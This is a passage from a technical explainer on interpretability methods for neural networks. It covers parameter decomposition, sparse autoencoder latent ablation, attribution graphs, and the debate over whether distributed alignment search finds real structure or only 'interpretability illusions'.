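They checked this on small networks where they could work out the right answer. The simplest was the toy model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues, with five features in two dimensions. They allowed 20 subcomponents, but only five ended up with a non-negligible size, one for each feature. The directions of these five matched the model's weights with a cosine similarity of 1.000, and their lengths averaged 99.3% of the correct ones. A model with 40 features in ten dimensions gave similar results.

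Ablating one of these five subcomponents stops the network from writing the corresponding feature and leaves what it writes for the others intact. Ablating a direction in the two-dimensional state cannot do this, because the features overlap there. The decomposition can separate the features because it acts on the matrix that creates the overlap, and that matrix's inputs still have a separate entry for each feature.

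The researchers then inserted an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, at the point where the features overlap. A sparse dictionary at such a layer can keep lowering its loss by learning more and finer units, even though the layer does the same thing to every input. Stochastic parameter decomposition found two subcomponents for the 2 × 2 matrix and again five for the features. This supports the claim about splitting, at least for a linear layer. But many pairs of subcomponents sum to the same identity matrix, so the two directions the method found have no individual meaning.

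Another network had to compute 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x) with only 50 neurons. The method split the MLP's input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per function, each connected to many neurons. Ablating a single neuron would have affected several functions at once. The method split the output matrix into 50 subcomponents that were active together on every input, and the researchers interpret them as a single part.

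The result for the output matrix is a weaker test, because Bushnaq and colleagues did not know in advance whether the matrix contained one part or 100. An earlier decomposition method had found 100. They consider the new answer more accurate, partly because it reproduces the network's computations more cleanly. The answer also depends on how strong the penalty on g is. When the penalty was too weak, several subcomponents responded to the same function, and when it was too strong, the output matrix split into roughly one subcomponent per function. Poor reconstruction can suggest that the penalty is too strong, but in a large model there is no known number of parts to check the result against.

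The method also found functions spread over two or three layers, though these results varied with the random seed. Each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so a further step is needed to group those that work together. In the toy models, the researchers could identify the groups by inspection.

### From toy models to language models

To apply the method to transformers, Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, added a small attention layer to the causal-importance function so that its prediction of g can depend on other tokens. A function that processes one token at a time may give the same importance to both occurrences of "bank" in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", although the second probably matters more for predicting what follows "manager".

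They first decomposed a two-layer transformer that had learned to find the earlier occurrence of a marker token and repeat the token after it. The first layer has to record, at the token after the marker, that it follows the marker. The second layer then uses this record to find the token and copy it. The decomposition recovered both steps. It used one subcomponent for each query, key and value matrix except the second layer's value matrix, which used 11, presumably because it has to carry the identity of one token out of 128.

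Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small on only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". This left 96 active subcomponents. In the first MLP, two were active only for parts of Bryant's name and one only for "Woods". When the researchers removed the directions corresponding to one athlete from the original model's weights, the probability of the correct sport fell sharply for that athlete and changed little for the other. The edited model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit did not erase the association from sport to athlete.

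Making the edit in the original model was important because, with so few sentences, most of the weights go unused, and training can build a new circuit from those unused weights that gives the right output. Christensen and Smith reduced this risk by replacing only a random subset of the layers at a time. The successful edit shows that the directions affect these predictions in GPT-2 itself. It doesn't prove that the model stores the facts there, since earlier research had found that editing a location can change a fact even if the model doesn't store the fact there.

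*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) decomposes a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It replaces the random ablations with adversarial ones, which search for the combination of masks that damages the output most. Random masks can miss harmful combinations. If the output fails only when ten particular masks are below one half and ten others are above it, a random draw finds the failure about once in a million attempts. A decomposition that still reproduces the model's output under adversarial masks therefore gives much stronger evidence that the subcomponents it marks as unimportant are unnecessary.

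Bushnaq and colleagues compared the learned subcomponents with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. They report that the subcomponents achieved a better trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction under the standard training objectives, showed less feature splitting and were comparably interpretable. In the attention layers, the subcomponents typically spanned several heads. One pair together detected "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Ablating single heads would divide such a mechanism among several units, much as ablating single neurons divides a distributed feature.

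They also used the subcomponents to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions, and its behaviour changed predictably. The model is less than a hundredth the size of the Llama model in the study of months and weekdays, so it is not yet known whether the method works on models that large.

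## Ablating and patching the latents of a sparse dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a set of directions, called a dictionary, and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. The dictionary is much larger than an orthogonal basis, which has only one direction per dimension. Each direction in the dictionary belongs to a unit called a latent, and researchers can ablate or patch latents much as they do neurons.

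### How a sparse autoencoder learns its directions

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model whose activation vectors have 512 entries. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, 64 for every entry. The encoder computes the latents' activations f from an activation vector x:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

The decoder turns them back into an approximation of x:

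x̂ = Df + b

The columns of the matrix D are the latents' directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length 1. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

loss = reconstruction error + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The reconstruction error measures the distance between x̂ and x. The second term, the sparsity penalty, pushes most activations to zero. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise double a direction's length and halve its activation, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Some newer SAEs enforce sparsity with a rule instead. A TopK SAE keeps only the k latents with the largest positive scores, and a JumpReLU SAE keeps only those with scores above a threshold.

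Neither term of the loss depends on how the model uses the activation vector. Training therefore does not guarantee that ablating a latent will change the output, or that any change will fit the texts on which the latent is active.

### More directions than dimensions

In a basis, every vector has exactly one set of coordinates. A dictionary with more directions than dimensions is not a basis in this sense, because the same vector can be written as a weighted sum of the dictionary's directions in many ways. The encoder determines which of these sums is used.

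Perfect reconstruction doesn't determine which directions training will find. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for a simple case in which every activation vector is a multiple of v = (1, 0). One latent along v and another along −v can rebuild all of these vectors. But latents along (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87) can also rebuild the positive multiples, since the two directions sum to (1, 0), and the negatives of those latents can rebuild the negative multiples. The first pair can make any angle between 0 and 90 degrees with v, so infinitely many TopK SAEs have zero error.

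These SAEs behave differently under ablation. If the activation vector is (1, 0), removing the latent along v leaves (0, 0). Removing one latent of the pair leaves (0.5, −0.87), which the network never produces because the second entry of its activations is always 0. A penalty on total activation would favour the single latent, since the total is 1 instead of 2, but a TopK rule with k of at least 2 allows either.

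### Editing one latent

An SAE splits an activation vector into contributions from its latents, a constant and a remainder:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

The remainder ε is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the SAE fails to rebuild. To change latent j from its activation fⱼ to a new value g, the researcher

1. runs the model and records x at the chosen site,
2. encodes x to get fⱼ,
3. picks g, which can be zero, the latent's mean activation or its activation on a source input,
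4. lets the model continue from x* = x + (g − fⱼ)vⱼ.

To edit several latents, the researcher adds one such term for each. Each term removes only that latent's contribution to the SAE's reconstruction, so overlapping directions cause no double counting and don't have to be made orthogonal first, as they do when projecting out several directions.

The formula leaves ε in place, so only the latent changes. Continuing from an edited reconstruction would also delete ε, which can do more damage than the ablation itself. The residual-stream SAEs of Marks and colleagues explained 85–96% of the activations' variance, yet replacing the activations with their reconstructions raised the model's loss by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer. An increase of 0.58 lowers the geometric mean of the model's probability for the correct next token by about 44%.

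The alternative is to delete ε from both runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) mostly compares the model's output on the full reconstruction with its output on the reconstruction minus one latent. This also isolates the latent's effect, but both runs start from a state that already differs from the model's own.

Keeping ε also has a drawback, because ε may contain part of the feature. If a latent captures only 80% of a feature's strength and ε holds the rest, ablating the latent leaves 20% of the feature available to later layers.

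### When the encoder misreads the activation vector

Three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart, were the example of superposition that no orthogonal basis could handle:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only feature 2 was active, at strength 1, projecting out feature 1's direction lowered feature 2's readout to 0.75. Ablating feature 1's latent in a dictionary with one latent per feature avoids this. Feature 1 is absent, so its latent's activation is 0, the ablation subtracts nothing, and feature 2's readout stays at 1. If both features are active at strength 1, the activation vector is (0.5, 0.87). The ablation then subtracts v₁ and leaves v₂, so feature 2's readout is again 1, while projection would leave 0.75.

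This works only if the encoder computes the strengths correctly. The simplest encoder takes the dot product of the activation vector with each direction and applies a ReLU. It gives the right strength when only one feature is active, but when features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, it gives 0.5 for each. Ablating latent 1 then subtracts 0.5v₁, the same vector that projection subtracts, so feature 2's readout is again 0.75.

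Better weights can't solve the problem. If at most two features are active, the activation vector (x₁, x₂) determines their strengths. Feature 1's strength is x₁ + 0.58x₂ when feature 2 is also active, but x₁ − 0.58x₂ when feature 3 is. A single ReLU unit has the same slope wherever it is active, so it can match only one of these formulas.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves a general version of this. If there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active at once, an encoder made of one linear map and a nonlinearity will necessarily get the activations wrong for some inputs, even if an ideal method could recover them for every input. One remedy is to keep the learned dictionary and find each input's activations by solving an optimisation problem.

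That remedy helps only if the dictionary has the right directions. In simulations with known features, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) replaced the SAE's encoder with such a solver and kept its dictionary. This still performed much worse than a method that also learned its own dictionary, so the SAE's directions were a larger problem than its encoder.

### Scoring latents with gradients

A model with an SAE at every layer has hundreds of thousands of latents, far too many to ablate one by one. Marks and colleagues estimate all their effects at once with a method called attribution patching. If m is the output measure, such as the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is", the estimated effect of changing latent j from its value fⱼ on the base to its value fⱼ′ on the source is

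effect ≈ (fⱼ′ − fⱼ) · ∂m/∂fⱼ

The derivative ∂m/∂fⱼ is the rate at which m changes with the latent's activation. If the activation is 2 on the base and 0 on the source, and the derivative is 0.3, the estimated effect is −0.6. Two forward passes and one backward pass give these numbers for every latent in the model.

The estimate assumes that the derivative stays constant over the whole change. Marks and colleagues compared estimated effects with true ones and found that the method was generally accurate but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. They therefore used integrated gradients, which averaged the derivative over ten points between the two values. This takes more compute but was much more accurate there.

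They score each reconstruction error ε in the same way, as one extra part of the network. This measures how much of a behaviour passes through information that the SAE doesn't capture, although nobody can interpret the error directly. If ε is computed as x − x̂, any change in fⱼ changes x̂ and ε by equal and opposite amounts, so their sum stays the same and every latent's derivative is zero. They avoid this by treating ε as a constant when they compute the derivatives for the latents.

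Latents and errors whose average effect exceeds a threshold form the nodes of a sparse feature circuit. The researchers estimate the nodes' effects on one another in a similar way and keep the strong connections. They first tested these circuits on subject-verb agreement. When a task has no natural source input, they use zero in place of fⱼ′.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues then used latent ablation to repair a biased classifier. They trained a linear classifier on a language model's activations to predict profession from biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender perfectly predicted profession in this training set, so the classifier could learn to detect either one. They tested it on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

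The classifier had mostly learned gender. With Pythia-70M as the language model, its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and gender 87.4% of the time.

The circuit the researchers found behind the classifier's predictions contained 67 latents in Pythia and 46 in the larger Gemma-2-2B. They looked at the texts that activated each latent most strongly and judged whether it was relevant to profession. One latent, for example, detected female-related words in women's biographies and promoted words such as "husband", while another detected words related to nursing. They judged 55 of the Pythia latents and 43 of the Gemma latents irrelevant and zero-ablated them. They then retrained the linear classifier on the ablated model's activations, using the same biased training set.

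The table gives accuracy on the balanced set, in percent. A classifier that ignores gender would score about 50 in the gender columns. The worst group is whichever combination of gender and profession has the lowest accuracy.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
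| Random latents ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| Irrelevant latents ablated | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neurons ablated, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Latents ablated, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
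| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

After ablation and retraining, the classifier was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data, although its own training data contained no male nurses or female professors. Ablation alone damaged Gemma's ability to recognise professions, but retraining repaired this without bringing back the dependence on gender. The concept bottleneck, a classifier whose only inputs are a text's similarities to 20 chosen keywords such as "hospital" and "faculty", did better on Gemma than ablation without retraining, but it requires the researcher to know in advance which concepts should matter.

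The two rows with balanced labels show the results of removing the 55 or 43 units most responsible for the classifier's use of gender, as measured on the balanced set. Choosing latents by human judgement worked about as well, without the extra labels. Removing neurons didn't help much even with the extra labels, because the neurons most involved in detecting gender also helped to detect the profession.

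The comparison with neurons has some limits. Many of these "neurons" are standard coordinates, such as entries of the residual stream, and MLP neurons might have done better. The researchers also mean-ablated the neurons but zero-ablated the latents.

The random control is also weak. In each of the Pythia SAEs, fewer than half of the latents were active even once in a sample of 512 tokens, so a random set of 55 contains many that are rarely active. Hoang and colleagues use a better control in their own ablations, a random set of latents that are active about as often and as strongly as the chosen ones.

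The experiment shows that ablation can remove an unwanted cue once someone has recognised its latents. It's a weaker test of whether people would recognise a cue they didn't expect, because the researchers built the gender bias into the training set themselves.

### Latents that split, absorb or merge features

An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still divide features among its latents in ways that make ablation misleading, as in feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, with no latent for punctuation in general. If the model uses the general category, ablating the comma latent tests only a small part of it. Researchers can instead ablate the related latents together, but they have to find them all first.

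Feature absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when one feature implies another, as "India" implies "Asia" in an example from *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025). The SAE may learn one latent for "India" and another for "Asia, except India". Ablating the second latent on a text about India then has no effect, because that latent is already inactive. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept of Asia when it processes text about India.

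*A is for Absorption* (2024) reproduced this in a small SAE trained on made-up features, where a specific feature occurred only together with a general one. The latent for the general feature stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific latent's direction became a combination of both features. Ablating the specific latent would therefore remove the general feature too.

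This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose both features have strength 1 and orthogonal directions. Two separate latents have a total activation of 2, while a single latent that points halfway between them needs an activation of only 1.41 to produce the same sum. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so minimizing the training loss favors the single latent.

To look for absorption, a researcher can train a probe for the general feature and find inputs on which the probe detects the feature but the feature's latent is inactive. If another latent is active on those inputs and its direction is close to the probe's, that latent has probably absorbed the feature.

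Small dictionaries have a different problem, which is that a single latent can mix correlated features. *Feature Hedging* (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two features, the second of which occurred only with the first. The latent mostly followed the first feature but included a component of the second about a quarter as large. When the two features tended to exclude each other, the latent included a negative component of the second. Ablating such a latent removes part of one feature and may add some of another. Since splitting gets worse as the dictionary grows, no single size is likely to avoid both problems.

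### Why a latent's label may not predict its effect

Researchers usually find latents by looking at when they are active. But, as with probes, a latent's activations can follow a behaviour closely even if the model does not use them. For example, a latent that is active on texts about Turkey might be labelled "Turkey", yet ablating it may not affect what the model writes about Turkey.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a vector whose two entries are always equal on ordinary inputs. If the output depends only on the second entry, each entry predicts it perfectly, but changing the first has no effect. The paper proves more generally that statistics from ordinary inputs can't determine the effect of an edit that moves the activations in a way those inputs never do.

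In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. A statistical method ranked the latents by how well their activations predicted the answer. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 40.3%, although the first edit was four times as large. The researchers picked this example after seeing the results, so it shows only that such cases exist.

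In a broader test, they ablated single latents in four models on tasks such as recalling capitals and simple addition. Gradient estimates like those described above correctly predicted in 91–97% of cases whether an ablation would raise or lower the probability of the answer. Predictions from a linear probe were correct in only 17–35% of cases.

The probe scored lower than a coin flip would, partly because of how Guo and colleagues set up the test. The probe read only the last token and predicted no change for latents that were never active there, and the researchers counted these predictions as wrong. But gradients also did better in a second test. Groups of latents chosen by gradient had larger ablation effects on new prompts than groups chosen by correlation, for every model and task.

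Gradient estimates become unreliable for large edits. Steering often uses such edits, adding a multiple of a latent's direction to make the model express something more strongly. The estimates remained useful when the added amount matched the latent's highest observed activation. At five times that amount, most were off by more than half the true effect. It is therefore best to shortlist latents with gradients and then run the actual intervention on each one.

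### Few latents push the output in one direction

A latent's effect may also vary between inputs. Ablating a latent always moves the activation vector along the same line, but later layers process this change differently depending on the rest of the input. Hoang and colleagues studied how much the effects vary, using three kinds of SAE, each with about 65,000 latents, on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

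The researchers chose two groups of latents. The first supports operations on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word that followed an earlier phrase. These latents were active on at least 90% of a task's examples. The second group is involved in recalling which country a city is in, and they found it by training a mask on the *RAVEL* benchmark.

The latents in the first group clearly affect the model's accuracy. Ablating all the selected latents together, with the reconstruction error kept in place, lowered accuracy in every task and SAE, by 4 to 82 percentage points. In a task whose prompt assigns labels to sets of words, ablating nine latents of the TopK SAE reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

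The researchers next removed each latent separately on up to 64 inputs and recorded how every logit changed. They scaled the resulting vectors of logit changes to the same length and checked whether they pointed in the same direction. The table leaves out latents for country recall that had a measurable effect on fewer than eight inputs.

| Latents | Number tested | One consistent direction | Other low-dimensional pattern |
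|---|---|---|---|
| Operations on the prompt, all SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 |
| Country recall, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 |
| Country recall, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 424 |
| Country recall, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 530 |

Almost no latent changed the output in a consistent direction. We would expect this of the latents that support copying if they work properly, because a latent that helps to copy a word should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. The result therefore counts against describing these latents by the words they promote, or expecting them to steer the model the same way everywhere, but not against ablating them.

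The result is more surprising for country recall, because one might expect a latent for France to promote "France" in any context. However, the comparison covers the model's whole vocabulary, so a latent could reliably raise the logit for "France" and still fail the test if its effects on thousands of other words varied. The mask also selected 12,900 latents from the ReLU SAE, many of which may have little to do with any particular country. The study covers only one layer of one model, and its thresholds for a "consistent" direction are conventions.

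### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder is a dictionary that predicts an MLP block's output from its input, so each latent stands for part of the block's computation, such as adding information about a country after detecting a city. Ablating a latent subtracts its contribution from the block's output. The error term is the difference between the block's true output and the transcoder's prediction.

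Researchers draw an attribution graph to see how latents in different layers affect one another. Each connection is a derivative that measures how quickly a later latent's score rises as an earlier latent's activation grows. Multiplying this derivative by the change in the earlier activation estimates the effect on the later latent without running the model again.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, shows that these predictions often fail for TopK SAEs. Suppose an SAE keeps the two latents with the highest scores, and the scores are 1.00, 0.50 and 0.49. If an ablation in the previous layer raises the third score to 0.51, the third latent's activation jumps from 0 to 0.51 and the second's drops from 0.50 to 0. An attribution graph keeps the original two latents selected, so it predicts no change.

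In five pairs of public TopK SAEs at neighbouring layers, zeroing one latent changed which latents the next layer's SAE selected in 74–89% of cases. In those cases, the latents that entered or left the selection accounted for most of the change in activations. Li proposes a "margin graph", which adds the predicted changes to all the scores and then reapplies the TopK rule. For one pair in Pythia-70M, this cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change.

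The problem is much smaller for ReLU SAEs, where a latent's activation grows gradually from zero instead of jumping. In the one ReLU pair that Li tested, the ordinary graph's error was only 0.075. The selection rule therefore matters to anyone who relies on an attribution graph.

More accurate latent activations did not lead to better predictions of the model's output. Li patched each graph's predicted activations into the model and measured how well they reproduced an ablation's effect on subject-verb agreement. The average error was 0.285 logits for the margin graph and 0.146 for the ordinary one. Predicting no effect would have given an error of 0.237.

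The reconstruction error explains this reversal. When one latent replaces another in the TopK selection, the reconstruction jumps but the model's own activation vector moves only a little, so the reconstruction error has to change by nearly the opposite amount. The test kept the error at its old value, which let the jump pass into the model uncorrected. The apparent switch from one latent to another was therefore largely a product of the TopK rule rather than a change in the model.

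Keeping the error term fixed is therefore safe when a researcher edits a latent directly at its own site, but not when she inserts latent activations predicted for a later layer. In that case, it is better to pass the edited activation vector through the model and encode the result. This was also faster on the data-centre GPU that Li used. For 48 ablations at one token position, rerunning the model's next block took 2.93 milliseconds, while building and using the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds.

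## Checking that a learned basis shows what the model uses

When a researcher trains a basis until intervening in it has the desired effect, the effect alone is weak evidence that the model uses that basis. A held-out test shows that the intervention also works on new inputs, but the model may compute its output differently when nobody intervenes. Several controls help detect this, and the first to run is the same search on a network that lacks the structure being sought. If the search succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is weak evidence that the structure exists in that network.

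### Searching an untrained network

Geiger and colleagues ran distributed alignment search (DAS) on frozen networks with random weights, using the equality task from their main experiment. Each input had 16 numbers, four for each object, and the networks answered at chance (50%). When the hidden layer was small, DAS could not raise interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). When the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input, IIA rose, although the network still couldn't do the task.

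A wide random layer computes many arbitrary functions of its input, and the weights after it respond to each one arbitrarily. Training the rotation can then find a combination that happens to produce the right labels. Wider layers give training more freedom to do this, because the number of free parameters in a rotation grows roughly with the square of the layer's width, from 120 for 16 units to about 500,000 for 1,000 units.

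Geiger and colleagues conclude that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviours from random structure, which fits their small networks better than their wide ones. We can't infer from their experiment how much IIA the search could produce in a language model, because a language model's activation vectors have thousands of entries, but its inputs also vary far more than 16 numbers can. The researcher has to measure this by repeating the whole search on an untrained copy of the model, with the same site, subspace size, training pairs and number of restarts. If the untrained copy reaches an IIA of 0.85, then 0.90 in the trained model is little evidence that the model uses the learned subspace.

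The random rotation in the Alpaca study is a different control because it keeps the trained model. It tests only whether training the rotation raised the score, which would also happen if the search exploited accidental structure.

### A swap that works through an unused pathway

A subspace can pass the test on an untrained network and still mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) that a swap can have exactly the predicted effect by activating a pathway that is inactive on every normal input. Their smallest example is a network that takes a number x, has the hidden state h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃.

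The output always equals x, which reaches it through h₃. The first unit, h₁, also holds x but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. They call the second unit, h₂, dormant because it is always 0, although changing it would affect the output.

Suppose x is 1 on the base input and 5 on the source. The table shows what happens when we swap the hidden state's component along each of four directions.

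| Direction swapped | Hidden state afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last direction combines the disconnected unit, h₁, with the dormant one, h₂. The two hidden states differ by (4, 0, 4), and the projection of this difference onto (1, 1, 0)/√2 is (2, 2, 0). Because h₁ differs between the two states, the swap changes h₂ from 0 to 2, and the output weight doubles that to 4. The unit that normally carries x, h₃, keeps its base value of 1.

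This works for every base and source, so the direction has perfect IIA and no held-out test would reveal the problem. Swapping h₁ alone leaves the output unchanged because h₁ varies between inputs but doesn't affect the output. Swapping h₂ alone also changes nothing because h₂, which does affect the output, has the same value for every input.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the task that Li and Janson used. In this task, the model completes a sentence about two people with the name that appears only once. According to earlier work on the circuit, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this information to find the other name. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads, but the earlier work found no significant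 contribution from it.

The researchers used DAS to learn two directions for the name's position, one in the neuron activations of that MLP and one in the residual stream just after it. They tested both on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. Normally the model prefers the correct name by about 3.5 logits. The table shows how much of this preference each swap removed on average, and how often the model switched to the wrong name. A figure above 100% means the swap reversed the average preference.

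| What the researchers swapped | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on what it writes. The "disconnected part" of the MLP direction lies in those dimensions. If the model uses the direction to pass on the name's position, removing this part should not weaken the effect, but it eliminated most of it. Swapping the whole MLP even made the model slightly more confident in the right name.

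The residual-stream direction lost little of its effect. The researchers had to define its disconnected part differently, because every part of the residual stream can affect some later component. They took three heads already known to find the correct name and used the dimensions that do not affect where those heads attend. A researcher studying a previously unstudied behaviour would not know which heads to use.

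When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they could still find a direction with an effect, and the effect was even stronger than with the original weights. They expect such directions in most MLPs between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Constructing one requires a direction that separates the inputs and another that can push the output the right way, and a wide MLP will almost always contain both.

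Factual recall in GPT-2 XL gave similar results. Swapping one MLP direction between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Eiffel Tower is in" could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when the direction's disconnected part was removed. The ROME method edits a fact by changing one MLP weight matrix. In layers 20 to 35, its edits were nearly equivalent to interventions on a single direction, and these interventions also depended on a disconnected part. This helps explain why editing can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

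### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary along disconnected directions, so a good direction can also have a disconnected part.

They show this for (0, 0, 1), the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful in the toy network. Removing its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with this remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the way to 5, so (0, 0, 1) fails the test.

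This result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Direct calculation shows that rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their code, improves the result, contrary to the reply's claim that it would make matters worse. The rescaled remainder is (0, 2, 1)/√5, the swap produces the state (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5. The suspect direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same rescaled remainder, so it passes too. Without rescaling, the suspect direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the faithful one. Neither version of the test can therefore identify the faithful direction in this network, because the output is a single number and only one direction in the hidden layer affects it. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so the drop from 46.7% to 13.5% is informative there.

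The reply's more basic point is that the toy network has no uniquely correct description. If we describe its hidden state using the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1), they contribute x, −x and x to the output. We could say that the third carries the signal and the first two cancel, or that the first carries it and the other two cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network but argue that it is less plausible in a language model, where the alternative description would have to mix the activations of an MLP with those of other components.

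Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. They regard switching 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any structure, and note that a swap can remove a large share of the model's preference while hardly changing its behaviour. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the swap has removed half of the preference. Makelov and colleagues respond to this kind of objection in their paper, pointing out that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components that each had an effect of this size could together change the answer.

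The reply's criticism of the factual recall experiment is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Any direction that makes the model return the source's answer fits that pair, and the training doesn't require it to work for other facts.

Both sides expect directions like the one in GPT-2's MLP to be common, but they disagree about whether such a direction reflects how the model works. Makelov and colleagues admit that nobody has a definition of the true mechanism that would settle the question. However, the experiment with random MLP weights gives a strong reason not to treat the direction as a discovery about that MLP, since a similar direction exists whatever the MLP has learned.

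A researcher who finds a direction among MLP neurons should remove its disconnected part, rescale the rest and repeat the swap. She should then swap the whole MLP. If both swaps have small effects, she shouldn't claim that the MLP normally carries the variable. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream instead, because everything earlier layers contribute at that position passes through it, so none of it can bypass the swap.

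Tracing where the variable enters also helps. Wu and colleagues traced the name's position and found an IIA of about 11% just before layer 8, 48% in the output of that layer's attention block and 69% after the whole layer. The attention block seems to add most of the information. No single head had an IIA above 0%, so searching the heads one at a time would have missed this information.

### Maps that can match anything

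A rotation is a limited kind of map, and the value of DAS depends on that. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens if the map from activations to new coordinates can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then has a perfect match in any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
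- Every layer has a different activation vector for each input.
- In every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

A perfect match means an IIA of 100% over all possible inputs. The assumptions are mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that untrained transformers almost surely satisfy the second assumption if we ignore rounding.

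A perfect match is possible, for example, when the map puts the variable's value in one coordinate and uses the others to identify the input. If the base and source have different values of the variable, the swap produces a combination of coordinates that no input has. The network's normal activations don't constrain which activation vector the map returns for each such combination, so the map can return one that leads to the right answer. If the two values are the same, the swap changes nothing, and the network gives the right answer because it already solves the task. A rotation doesn't have this freedom, because the base, the source and the chosen subspace fully determine the new activation vector.

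Sutter and colleagues then trained flexible maps, using small invertible neural networks, and tested them on held-out pairs. In the equality network, results with rotations had suggested that the two equalities are easy to swap in the first layer but not in the third. The flexible maps reached near-perfect IIA in all three layers, but they also reached more than 80% IIA on an untrained network.

The second task was indirect object identification in Pythia language models, with one variable for the order of the names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% even in untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map had a nearly perfect IIA from the start. A rotation's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came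 close to 100% only at the end of training.

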